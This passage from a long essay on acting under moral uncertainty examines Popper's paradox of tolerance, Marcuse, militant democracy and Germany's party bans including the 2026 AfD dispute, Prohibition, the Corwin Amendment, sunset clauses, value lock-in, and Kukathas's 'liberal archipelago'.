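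Some claims about who counts morally have better support than others. The claim that enslaved people counted had unusually strong support, partly because they could speak for themselves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued in an 1852 speech that slaveholders had conceded the point in their own laws. Virginia punished Black people with death for seventy-two crimes, only two of which carried the same penalty for white people, and nobody threatens a creature with death for breaking a law unless they believe it can understand the law. Fetuses and pigs can't provide this kind of evidence. They may still have moral claims, but their defenders have to rely more on a theory that the other side rejects.

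The reply from harm shifts the dispute without ending it, because the arithmetic that would have justified a hesitant abolitionist would also justify a hesitant opponent of abortion and a hesitant vegetarian, each with a 9% chance of being right.

### Popper's paradox

Toleration could also fail by protecting people who mean to end it. The philosopher Karl Popper, who left Vienna the year before the Nazis took Austria, described this problem in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", because people who tolerate the intolerant without limit will be unable to defend a tolerant society against them.

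Popper's next sentences are less famous and more cautious. He wrote that suppressing intolerant philosophies "would certainly be most unwise" as long as argument can counter them and public opinion can keep them in check. He claimed only a right to suppress them if necessary. Suppression might become necessary because such movements may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to answer arguments "by the use of their fists or pistols".

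These conditions mostly concern behaviour that an outsider can observe, and they limit Popper's exception more than its popular version suggests. But Popper ends the note with a more sweeping claim, that a movement preaching intolerance puts itself outside the law and that the state should treat incitement to intolerance as a crime, like incitement to murder or to a revival of the slave trade. That leaves open who decides what counts as preaching intolerance. The British students who disrupted Israeli speakers in the 1970s thought they were applying such a rule.

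Lewis's treaty of toleration would cover even fanatics who will not keep it, whereas Popper would exclude them when the danger becomes real. Rawls took a middle position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others restrict it, but that they should restrict it only when they have good reason to think their own safety and free institutions are in danger. Otherwise they should leave the sect alone and hope that living in freedom will soften it.

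### Marcuse's one-sided tolerance

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who had also fled the Nazis, drew a much bolder conclusion in his 1965 essay "Repressive Tolerance". Mill defended free discussion on the assumption that people can think for themselves, but Marcuse denied that they could in modern industrial societies, where the people who own the media and run the institutions shape what everyone else finds believable. He argued that impartial tolerance in such a society protects those already in power, because people can hear both a radical's pamphlet and a government's broadcasts but believe only the broadcasts.

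Marcuse proposed "intolerance against movements from the Right and toleration of movements from the Left". He would have withdrawn freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promoted aggression, armament or racial and religious discrimination, and also from those that opposed extending public services and medical care. He thought that if democracies had stopped tolerating Nazi leaders early, the world might have avoided Auschwitz and a world war.

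Marcuse's premise and his example deserve to be taken seriously. Debate favours the side that is right only if it works well, and he had reasons to think it works badly. But if most people cannot judge for themselves, someone must judge for them, and Marcuse was vague about who. He suggested anyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously. In a 1968 postscript he denied wanting rule by an intellectual elite and wrote that the alternative was a struggle for real democracy. He presented the intolerance he called for as an emergency measure, but gave no test for when the emergency would be over.

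The transfer argument is especially strong against Marcuse's proposal, because the people he wanted to restrict were more powerful than he was. In 1968 a post of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, offered the University of California $20,000 to buy out his contract. The university kept him on until he retired, largely because it was still committed to the impartial tolerance he had criticised.

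### Militant democracy

The lawyer Karl Loewenstein, who had lost his post in Munich in 1933, wanted to restrict enemies of democracy without abandoning democracy's own institutions. In two articles of 1937 he argued that fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for taking power. Fascists used free speech, elections and parliaments to win followers by emotion, and would abolish all three once they had won, so democracies had to become "militant". Loewenstein surveyed the laws that European countries had passed to defend themselves, such as bans on party uniforms, private armies and subversive parties, and judged that these had helped Finland, Belgium and Czechoslovakia hold off their fascists. Democrats should do what was needed, he wrote, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He justified the suspension of rights only as a temporary measure.

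The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, was less tolerant than people suggest when they cite it as proof that he was right. Its government banned the Nazi party after the failed putsch of 1923, and most German states stopped Hitler from speaking in public for some years afterwards. In April 1932 the government banned the Nazis' private army, but a new chancellor lifted the ban two months later. Weimar had the legal means to fight the Nazis but lacked people in office determined to keep using them.

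The Weimar Republic also had an emergency power, Article 48 of its constitution. Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president and a Social Democrat, invoked it more than 130 times, in part to put down uprisings from left and right. In February 1933, with Hitler as chancellor, President Hindenburg used the same article to suspend civil liberties throughout Germany. The Nazis would probably have found another way without Article 48. Even so, they ended the republic with the help of a power that democrats had used to defend it.

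### Germany's party bans

West Germany's founders put a form of militant democracy into their constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Parties are unconstitutional if, by their aims or their supporters' behaviour, they seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order or endanger the country's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and only at the request of the federal government or either house of parliament, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat.

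Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that the court has banned two parties in its 75 years. It dissolved the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, in 1952, and the Communist Party in 1956. The government had applied for both bans in 1951, according to *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*. The power to seek bans had therefore not passed to the government's opponents, but it was used against more than neo-Nazis almost at once. The Communists won only 2.2% of the vote in 1953, but the court held that it could ban a party even if the party had no prospect of success. By the lawyer Alexander von Brünneck's estimate, prosecutors investigated about 125,000 people for Communist activity between 1951 and 1968, and courts convicted six or seven thousand. Some of them had already been in Hitler's camps.

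The court later set much tighter limits on itself in two cases against the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. The first collapsed in 2003, chiefly because the intelligence services had informants among the party's leaders (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). The judges could not be sure how much of the evidence against the party the state itself had produced. The Bundesrat tried again in 2013, after the authorities had withdrawn their informants.

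In 2017 the court unanimously refused to ban the NPD, although it found that the party wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and resembled the Nazis. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) calls a party ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against an organised enemy, "albeit a double-edged one". Reduced to steps, a ban requires that

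1. the party aims to undermine or abolish human dignity, democracy or the rule of law,
2. it works systematically towards that aim, since a ban is not a way of prohibiting opinions, and
3. there are specific and weighty signs that it could succeed.

The NPD met the first two conditions but not the third. It had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains that the judges expressly dropped the standard they had used against the Communists. Under the new standard, the 1956 ban would have been much harder to justify. Parliament responded by amending the constitution to let the court impose a milder penalty, cutting off state funding to such parties, and the court applied it to the NPD in 2024.

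The third condition matches Popper's advice to leave intolerant movements alone while argument and public opinion can contain them. It also creates a problem of timing. In the invented figures below, the end of democracy is a harm of 1,000, and a ban does a harm of 4 for every 1% of voters who lose their party.

| Party | Chance of winning power | Chance it would then end democracy | Expected harm | Cost of a ban |
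|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly hostile, 1% of the vote | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9 | 4 |
| Openly hostile, 10% | 8% | 90% | 72 | 40 |
| Disputed aims, 25%, as its critics see it | 30% | 60% | 180 | 100 |
| Disputed aims, 25%, as its defenders see it | 30% | 20% | 60 | 100 |

A ban is easiest to defend in the situation described in the table's second row, which may last only a few years of a party's life. Later, the decision depends on a judgement about what the party would do in office. Its rivals are poorly placed to make that judgement because people tend to think that others care more about power than they do, as Elster and colleagues found. The table also assumes that a ban would work, but the party's voters might move to a successor.

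### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD) belongs in the last two rows. Founded in 2013, it is now the largest opposition party in the Bundestag. In May 2025 the federal domestic intelligence agency classified it as confirmed right-wing extremist, largely because of statements that distinguish ethnic Germans from citizens with immigrant roots. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne told the agency to stop using the label until a full ruling. Shelton and Hallam (2026), in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*, report that the judges found evidence of unconstitutional positions in the party but not enough to show that they dominated the party as a whole. The agency still treats the AfD as a suspected case, one level lower. By 9 December the agency had set out its reasons for the higher classification, according to Jüdische Allgemeine's *Verfassungsschutz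 legt Begründung für AfD-Einstufung vor* (2026).

Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that in August 2026 Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, called for a narrower case against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, concentrating on four eastern branches. That would partly address the Cologne court's doubt. Penalties short of a ban have already begun. In the same month, Brandenburg prohibited AfD advertising in schools because the state's intelligence agency had classified the local branch as extremist.

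The AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt in September, and on 8 December the state's parliament elected Ulrich Siegmund premier, making him the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that Siegmund received 44 votes in a secret ballot, although the AfD has only 39 seats, so at least five members of other parties supported him. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it a watershed but accepted that both votes had been democratic and lawful.

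Ten of the sixteen states asked for a joint federal and state working group to examine a ban on the AfD or a cut in its funding. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* reports that the Bundesrat will take up the request on 18 December and that Bremen's government regards a majority as certain. The group is to report by November 2027, and the Cologne court begins its main hearings in March 2027. The Greens in the Bundestag are also pushing again for a ban, but Schulze (2026), in *Bundestag-Grüne für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, reports that the Christian Democrats are holding back.

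The two camps in effect disagree about whether Popper's condition has been met. Tim Klüssendorf, the Social Democrats' general secretary, warned that the AfD might sweep away a country that relied on argument alone. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, expects a case to take years and probably fail, and would rather win back the party's voters. Markus Söder, who leads Bavaria's conservatives, fears making martyrs of the party. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argued that excluding a competitor would damage trust in the state and leave the voters' concerns about migration and the economy unresolved. In a May 2026 poll cited by Correctiv, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

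The transfer argument has become a practical matter in Saxony-Anhalt. The state's intelligence agency, which has classified the local AfD as extremist since 2023, is a department of the interior ministry, and an AfD-led government will now run that ministry. It could order the agency to stop watching the party and watch the party's opponents instead. State prosecutors, who apply the law against incitement, answer to the state's justice minister. The power to ban parties would be much harder to take over. Even an AfD chancellor who applied to ban a rival would have to persuade at least six of eight Constitutional Court judges, whom the Bundestag and Bundesrat choose by two-thirds majorities.

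## Rules that keep moral errors correctable

Rules that are hard to change, such as the German constitution's rule that only a court can ban a party, protect people from future governments, but they also make any mistake they contain hard to correct. Williams argued that liberal societies are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it, and then asked what they should do before they discover what it is.

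### Looking for the mistake

Williams thinks a whole society cannot avoid moral mistakes by being cautious on every question. A person who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them, but a society may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, the money it spends on conservation is not available for the hungry, and it cannot guard against a mistake nobody has thought of. Doing as little as possible would not work either, because the society would neglect people it ought to help and its children would be as ignorant as their parents.

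Williams would rather society invest in discovering its moral errors. Suppose a philosopher works out that killing self-aware creatures is wrong, a scientist discovers that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer designs a fishing net that spares them. Dolphins benefit only once someone combines these results and convinces the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. A society therefore needs research in both ethics and science, specialists who talk to each other, and a public debate in which good ideas beat bad ones. Williams doubts that the United States has such a debate, since many voters and legislators still reject evolution.

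Williams reasons that if the undiscovered wrong is comparable to slavery, finding it sooner is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war. These might include lower living standards to pay for science and education, less privacy so that researchers can collect social and psychological data, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children. Williams would adopt them only if evidence showed that they speed up moral progress.

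Correcting a mistake also costs money. Britain could buy out its colonial slave owners in 1833 partly because it was rich. If Americans decided to stop eating meat, half a million meat-processing workers would need other jobs. Williams therefore wants governments to save for moral emergencies as they stockpile for military ones.

### Laws written to last

Williams objects mainly to the form Prohibition took. Congress could have asked the states for the power to regulate alcohol, and a later Congress could then have changed the rules by an ordinary vote. Instead, the Eighteenth Amendment itself banned the making, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. People who had seen the ban's effects could not lift it without the approval of two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

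Its supporters had counted on this. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) quotes an Anti-Saloon League leader who pointed out that thirteen of the forty-eight states could block repeal. The thirteen smallest together had less than 5% of the population. Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, one of the amendment's authors, thought repeal about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Some opponents of the amendment, including the lawyer Clarence Darrow and the journalist Walter Lippmann, also thought repeal impossible at first and suggested nullifying the amendment in practice.

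In December 1927 eighteen men met in Washington, at the home of a former senator who had recently lost his seat for opposing Prohibition, to plan a repeal campaign that most observers thought hopeless. The states completed repeal on 5 December 1933, less than six years later. TIME teased Sheppard in *Humming Bird to Mars* when Texas became the 23rd state in a row to vote for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 7* (2023) attributes the turn against Prohibition to widespread defiance, crime, harsh but ineffective enforcement, and the government's need for tax revenue during the Depression. Repeal left each state free to ban alcohol, and a few did so until the middle of the century.

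The Prohibition amendment was eventually repealed, but that took an economic collapse as well as a good campaign. The drinkers it punished could vote and publish newspapers, unlike the enslaved people whom the Corwin Amendment concerned.

Congress passed that amendment in March 1861, by exactly the two-thirds it needed in the Senate, to reassure the slave states. It would have barred any future amendment giving Congress power to abolish or interfere with slavery in a state. Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express and irrevocable", and his old opponent Stephen Douglas led the case for it in the Senate. Williams thinks even slavery's defenders should have refused, because they might have been wrong and a disastrous war was better than making such a mistake irrevocable.

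The law professor Bryant (2003), in *Stopping Time*, whom Williams cites for the example, argues that the amendment would have failed to bind anyone. Douglas had claimed that it would be as secure as the clause that guarantees every state equal votes in the Senate, which the constitution itself exempts from ordinary amendment. Senator James Mason of Virginia replied that "the power which makes a Constitution can unmake it", so neither guarantee was binding. Bryant rejects both positions:

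1. The convention of 1787 broke the existing rules for changing the constitution and admitted it. It appealed directly to the people, so it could set limits on later amendments.
2. The Corwin Amendment's supporters claimed authority only under the amendment procedure that the convention had created.
3. Everyone who uses that procedure has the same power, just as each Congress can repeal the laws of the last.
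4. So whatever three-quarters of the states had added, three-quarters could have removed.

*The Unamendable Corwin Amendment* (Albert, 2013) also finds gaps in the amendment's text. The amendment denied power over slavery to Congress but not to the president or to voters in a referendum, and nothing in it prevented its own repeal.

The slave states hardly needed the Corwin Amendment, because fifteen of the thirty-four states allowed slavery and nine were enough to block any amendment. Its main effect would have been moral, as Senator James Simmons of Rhode Island expected, because states that had solemnly promised to leave slavery alone would not go back on their word. The Civil War halted ratification after a handful of states had approved it. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Repealing Rhode Island's Ratification of the Corwin Amendment* (2026), legislators withdrew their state's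 approval after 165 years, pointing out that Congress had set no deadline and other states could still ratify the amendment.

Williams recommends the opposite technique, the sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators vote to keep it. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, opponents need 51 votes to repeal an ordinary law, and 67 if the constitution protects it. If the law has a sunset clause, renewing it takes 51 votes. When 15 members do not care about the law and abstain, 35 opponents are enough to end it, because only 50 members are left to renew it. A minority can therefore end a good law as easily as a bad one.

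The US Constitution put an expiry date on one protection for slavery. It forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day of that year. The independent counsel law also had an expiry date, so Congress could end it by doing nothing. But legislators can remove the date. In 2001 Congress set expiry dates for sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Renewal can also become a habit. Congress wrote the strongest parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to last five years, then renewed them four times. The last renewal, in 2006, passed the Senate 98 to 0 but kept a formula based on voting figures more than thirty years old. The Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013 because it was out of date.

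### Decisive action and limited power

Williams wants a society that can do whatever it judges necessary as soon as it sees its error. If the case against enforcement is right, people should not build that kind of power.

Ending a moral wrong conflicts with limiting the state's power to enforce moral views mainly when private citizens commit the wrong. Ending child labour, segregation and perhaps factory farming takes inspectors, fines and courts, which another government could use for other purposes. When a government commits the wrong, as in sterilising people, imprisoning men for homosexual acts or sending back fugitive slaves, it needs only to tell its officials to stop.

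Williams's willingness to give up privacy is the weakest part of the proposal. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded every resident's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands did not survive the war. Privacy also protects the people who discover moral mistakes. In 1956 Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, whose members risked losing their jobs or worse if their neighbours found out they belonged. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could keep the list private. With less privacy, researchers might have had better data on racial attitudes in Alabama, but fewer people would have been willing to challenge those attitudes.

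Williams thinks measures that reduce freedom and happiness somewhat may be justified in the short run, while admitting that they may need reversing one day. This is reasonable for a cut to a school budget, which a later government can restore. It is much less reasonable for measures that make objecting dangerous, because reversing them depends on people who object.

### Binding successors

A flexible constitution is also dangerous, because a faction that wins once can rewrite the rules under which it might lose. The Weimar constitution let two-thirds of parliament amend almost any part of it. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building, parliament voted by more than two-thirds to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. West Germany's founders therefore barred amendments to the principles of human dignity and democracy. Albert contrasts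 the explicit wording of that ban with the Corwin Amendment's.

Like the Corwin Amendment, an unamendable guarantee of rights binds people who may know more than those who wrote it. But the Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery from the objections of its critics and victims, whereas a guarantee of free speech protects critics, including those who want to repeal the guarantee. Entrenching the freedom to speak, vote and publish therefore keeps other mistakes correctable. Entrenching a ban on alcohol does not do this, because it preserves one judgement about alcohol.

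Some entrenched rules do not fit that distinction well. Equal votes in the Senate are procedural, yet they give Wyoming's 600,000 people as much say as California's 39 million, and no ordinary amendment can take them away without Wyoming's consent. Limits on government can also protect private wrongs. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed young children, but two years later the Supreme Court held that it lacked the power to do so. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed another law in 1938, which the Court upheld in 1941. Children therefore worked legally in many American mills for about twenty years after Congress had voted to stop it.

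The philosopher William MacAskill applies the worry about binding successors to whole civilisations. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns against "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes dominant and stops changing. If the Romans had locked in their values, people might still keep slaves. MacAskill names advanced AI as one route to lock-in, since machines do not age and could enforce their makers' values indefinitely. He would like humanity to postpone irreversible choices and debate what a good society would be, for centuries if necessary. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) adds that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. Hill's councillors could entrench their views in a similar way by appointing the book board for twenty years and letting it decide which political pamphlets the library stocks.

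MacAskill accepts that preventing lock-in requires some lock-in, because the most aggressive cultures may eliminate the rest unless some institutions are firm enough to stop them. He suggests international rules to keep any one country from growing too populous. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, that a central power able to limit competition between countries, or to supervise centuries of debate, could fix its own values on everyone. His objection is the transfer argument applied on the largest scale. Hanson also thinks that lasting institutions seldom keep the same values, since firms, clubs and cities can survive for centuries while changing theirs completely.

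### Punishment by known rules

Any society will punish some conduct, so it needs rules about how to do it. Scott Alexander proposed a minimal one in *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness*, on Slate Star Codex, after banning readers who had shamed others for promiscuity. He would let people who want to punish some behaviour argue for a common rule against it, but not punish anyone on their own initiative. Similarly, taxation is tolerable and robbery for a good cause is not, because with taxation everybody knows what they owe and nobody has to spend money on protection.

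Alexander gives two reasons. Known rules let people stay out of trouble, but freelance punishers have conflicting standards. One shames a woman for having too many lovers and another for having too few. Coordinated punishment should also be rarer, because one person can attack a stranger in an alley, but passing a law takes about half the population. He writes that as a Jew he would be frightened by skinheads beating up Jews but untroubled by skinheads circulating a petition to expel them, since almost nobody would sign it.

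He calls the rule a minimum bar and says it would be insane to conclude that whatever is legal is right. He also admits that his safety depends on the skinheads failing to persuade 51% of voters. Virginia easily met this minimum when it sterilised Carrie Buck. It had a statute, a hearing and an appeal to the Supreme Court, although Buck's lawyer was a former director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her. A commenter on the post, Eric Rall, pointed out another problem: because taxation is orderly, governments can take far more than thieves could. Orderly procedures also let governments punish on a larger scale, as India's sterilisation campaign showed.

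The rule is still useful against enforcement that the public doesn't notice. It would allow Hill's book board, which votes in the open, but not a librarian who quietly stops ordering River's favourite novels or a campaign to get someone fired for an opinion that no rule forbids.

### No final say

In *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993), the American journalist Jonathan Rauch proposed stricter rules, though for deciding what counts as knowledge rather than whom to punish. The first is that nobody gets the final say, so a claim is established only if people can test it and only for as long as it survives their tests. The second is that nobody has personal authority, so a test must give the same result whoever carries it out. People remain free to believe and say what they like, but a creationist cannot insist that biology teachers present creation as knowledge.

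On a book board, these rules would stop a pastor, a parent or a member of a minority from settling a case just by saying that a novel is harmful. The board would have to show its evidence and could never close a case for good. This is a higher standard than Alexander's, and it answers Mill's worry that censors destroy the means of discovering their mistakes.

But moral claims seldom pass the second test, because equally careful readers can disagree about whether a novel corrupts anyone. Rauch's rules may then establish neither view, but the town still has to decide which books to buy.

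Rauch thinks criticism improves moral beliefs too, and in a later edition he offered the treatment of gay people as evidence. In 1957 the US Army's map service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny for being gay. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case, and he spent the following decades arguing in public that homosexuality was neither a sickness nor a sin. Rauch, who is gay, believes that such open argument did more for gay people than any ban on hateful speech could have. Rauch's rules kept the error correctable, but they did not protect people from it in the meantime, and the government did not apologise to Kameny until 2009.

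### Places people can leave

Some people may prefer to move rather than wait for others to accept their moral views. MacAskill has suggested founding cities on rival principles, such as Marxism and anarchism, to find out which makes the best society. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls proposals of this sort quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive. MacAskill wants many sets of values to survive so that people can keep exploring, but the philosopher Schliesser argues in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) that real pluralism also means tolerating closed-minded people who don't want to explore.

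In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that the worst fate is having to act against one's conscience, so a person's basic interest is in not being forced into ways of life they find repugnant. Schliesser thinks torture might be worse but agrees that acting against one's conscience is a very bad fate. Kukathas concludes that a free society should be like a group of islands, each with its own authority. Each authority may be as strict as it likes, provided that nobody has to join its island and everybody may leave.

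This limits the harm of moral error in a way that elections cannot. If River wins the town, Hill's families can move to the next one, so a mistake in one place does not affect everyone. The arrangement also lets people compare results, as the Chinese county with a two-child rule did by accident. It is hardest on people who cannot easily leave. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba after joining another church had no claim to any of its property, although they had worked there all their lives.

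Slaves could not leave, so Douglas's policy of local choice did not create an archipelago in Kukathas's sense. Children born into a community may also be unable to leave. Alexander overlooks them when he says an archipelago is the one arrangement that would make him completely safe from skinheads, because the most they could do is found their own society, where their rules "cannot possibly hurt anyone".

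Kukathas recognised the difficulty but accepted that communities might leave children unschooled, arrange their marriages or refuse them ordinary medical care. His appeal to conscience gives young children little protection, since they do not yet have convictions to violate. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist philosopher, argued in 2002 that girls in strict communities often have the least chance of leaving, because early marriage and poor schooling leave them nowhere to go. The US Supreme Court faced a mild form of the problem in 1972, when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have asked the children, who might want to be pianists or astronauts.

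A reasonable amendment to Kukathas's scheme would guarantee every child enough schooling to live outside their community, some knowledge of life there, and help in leaving as an adult. That requires a common authority with the right to enter each community and overrule parents, and such authorities make mistakes too. From about 1910 to 1970, Australian officials took many Aboriginal children from their families, often sincerely believing they were rescuing the children. A national inquiry in 1997 estimated that officials had taken between one in ten and one in three Aboriginal children.
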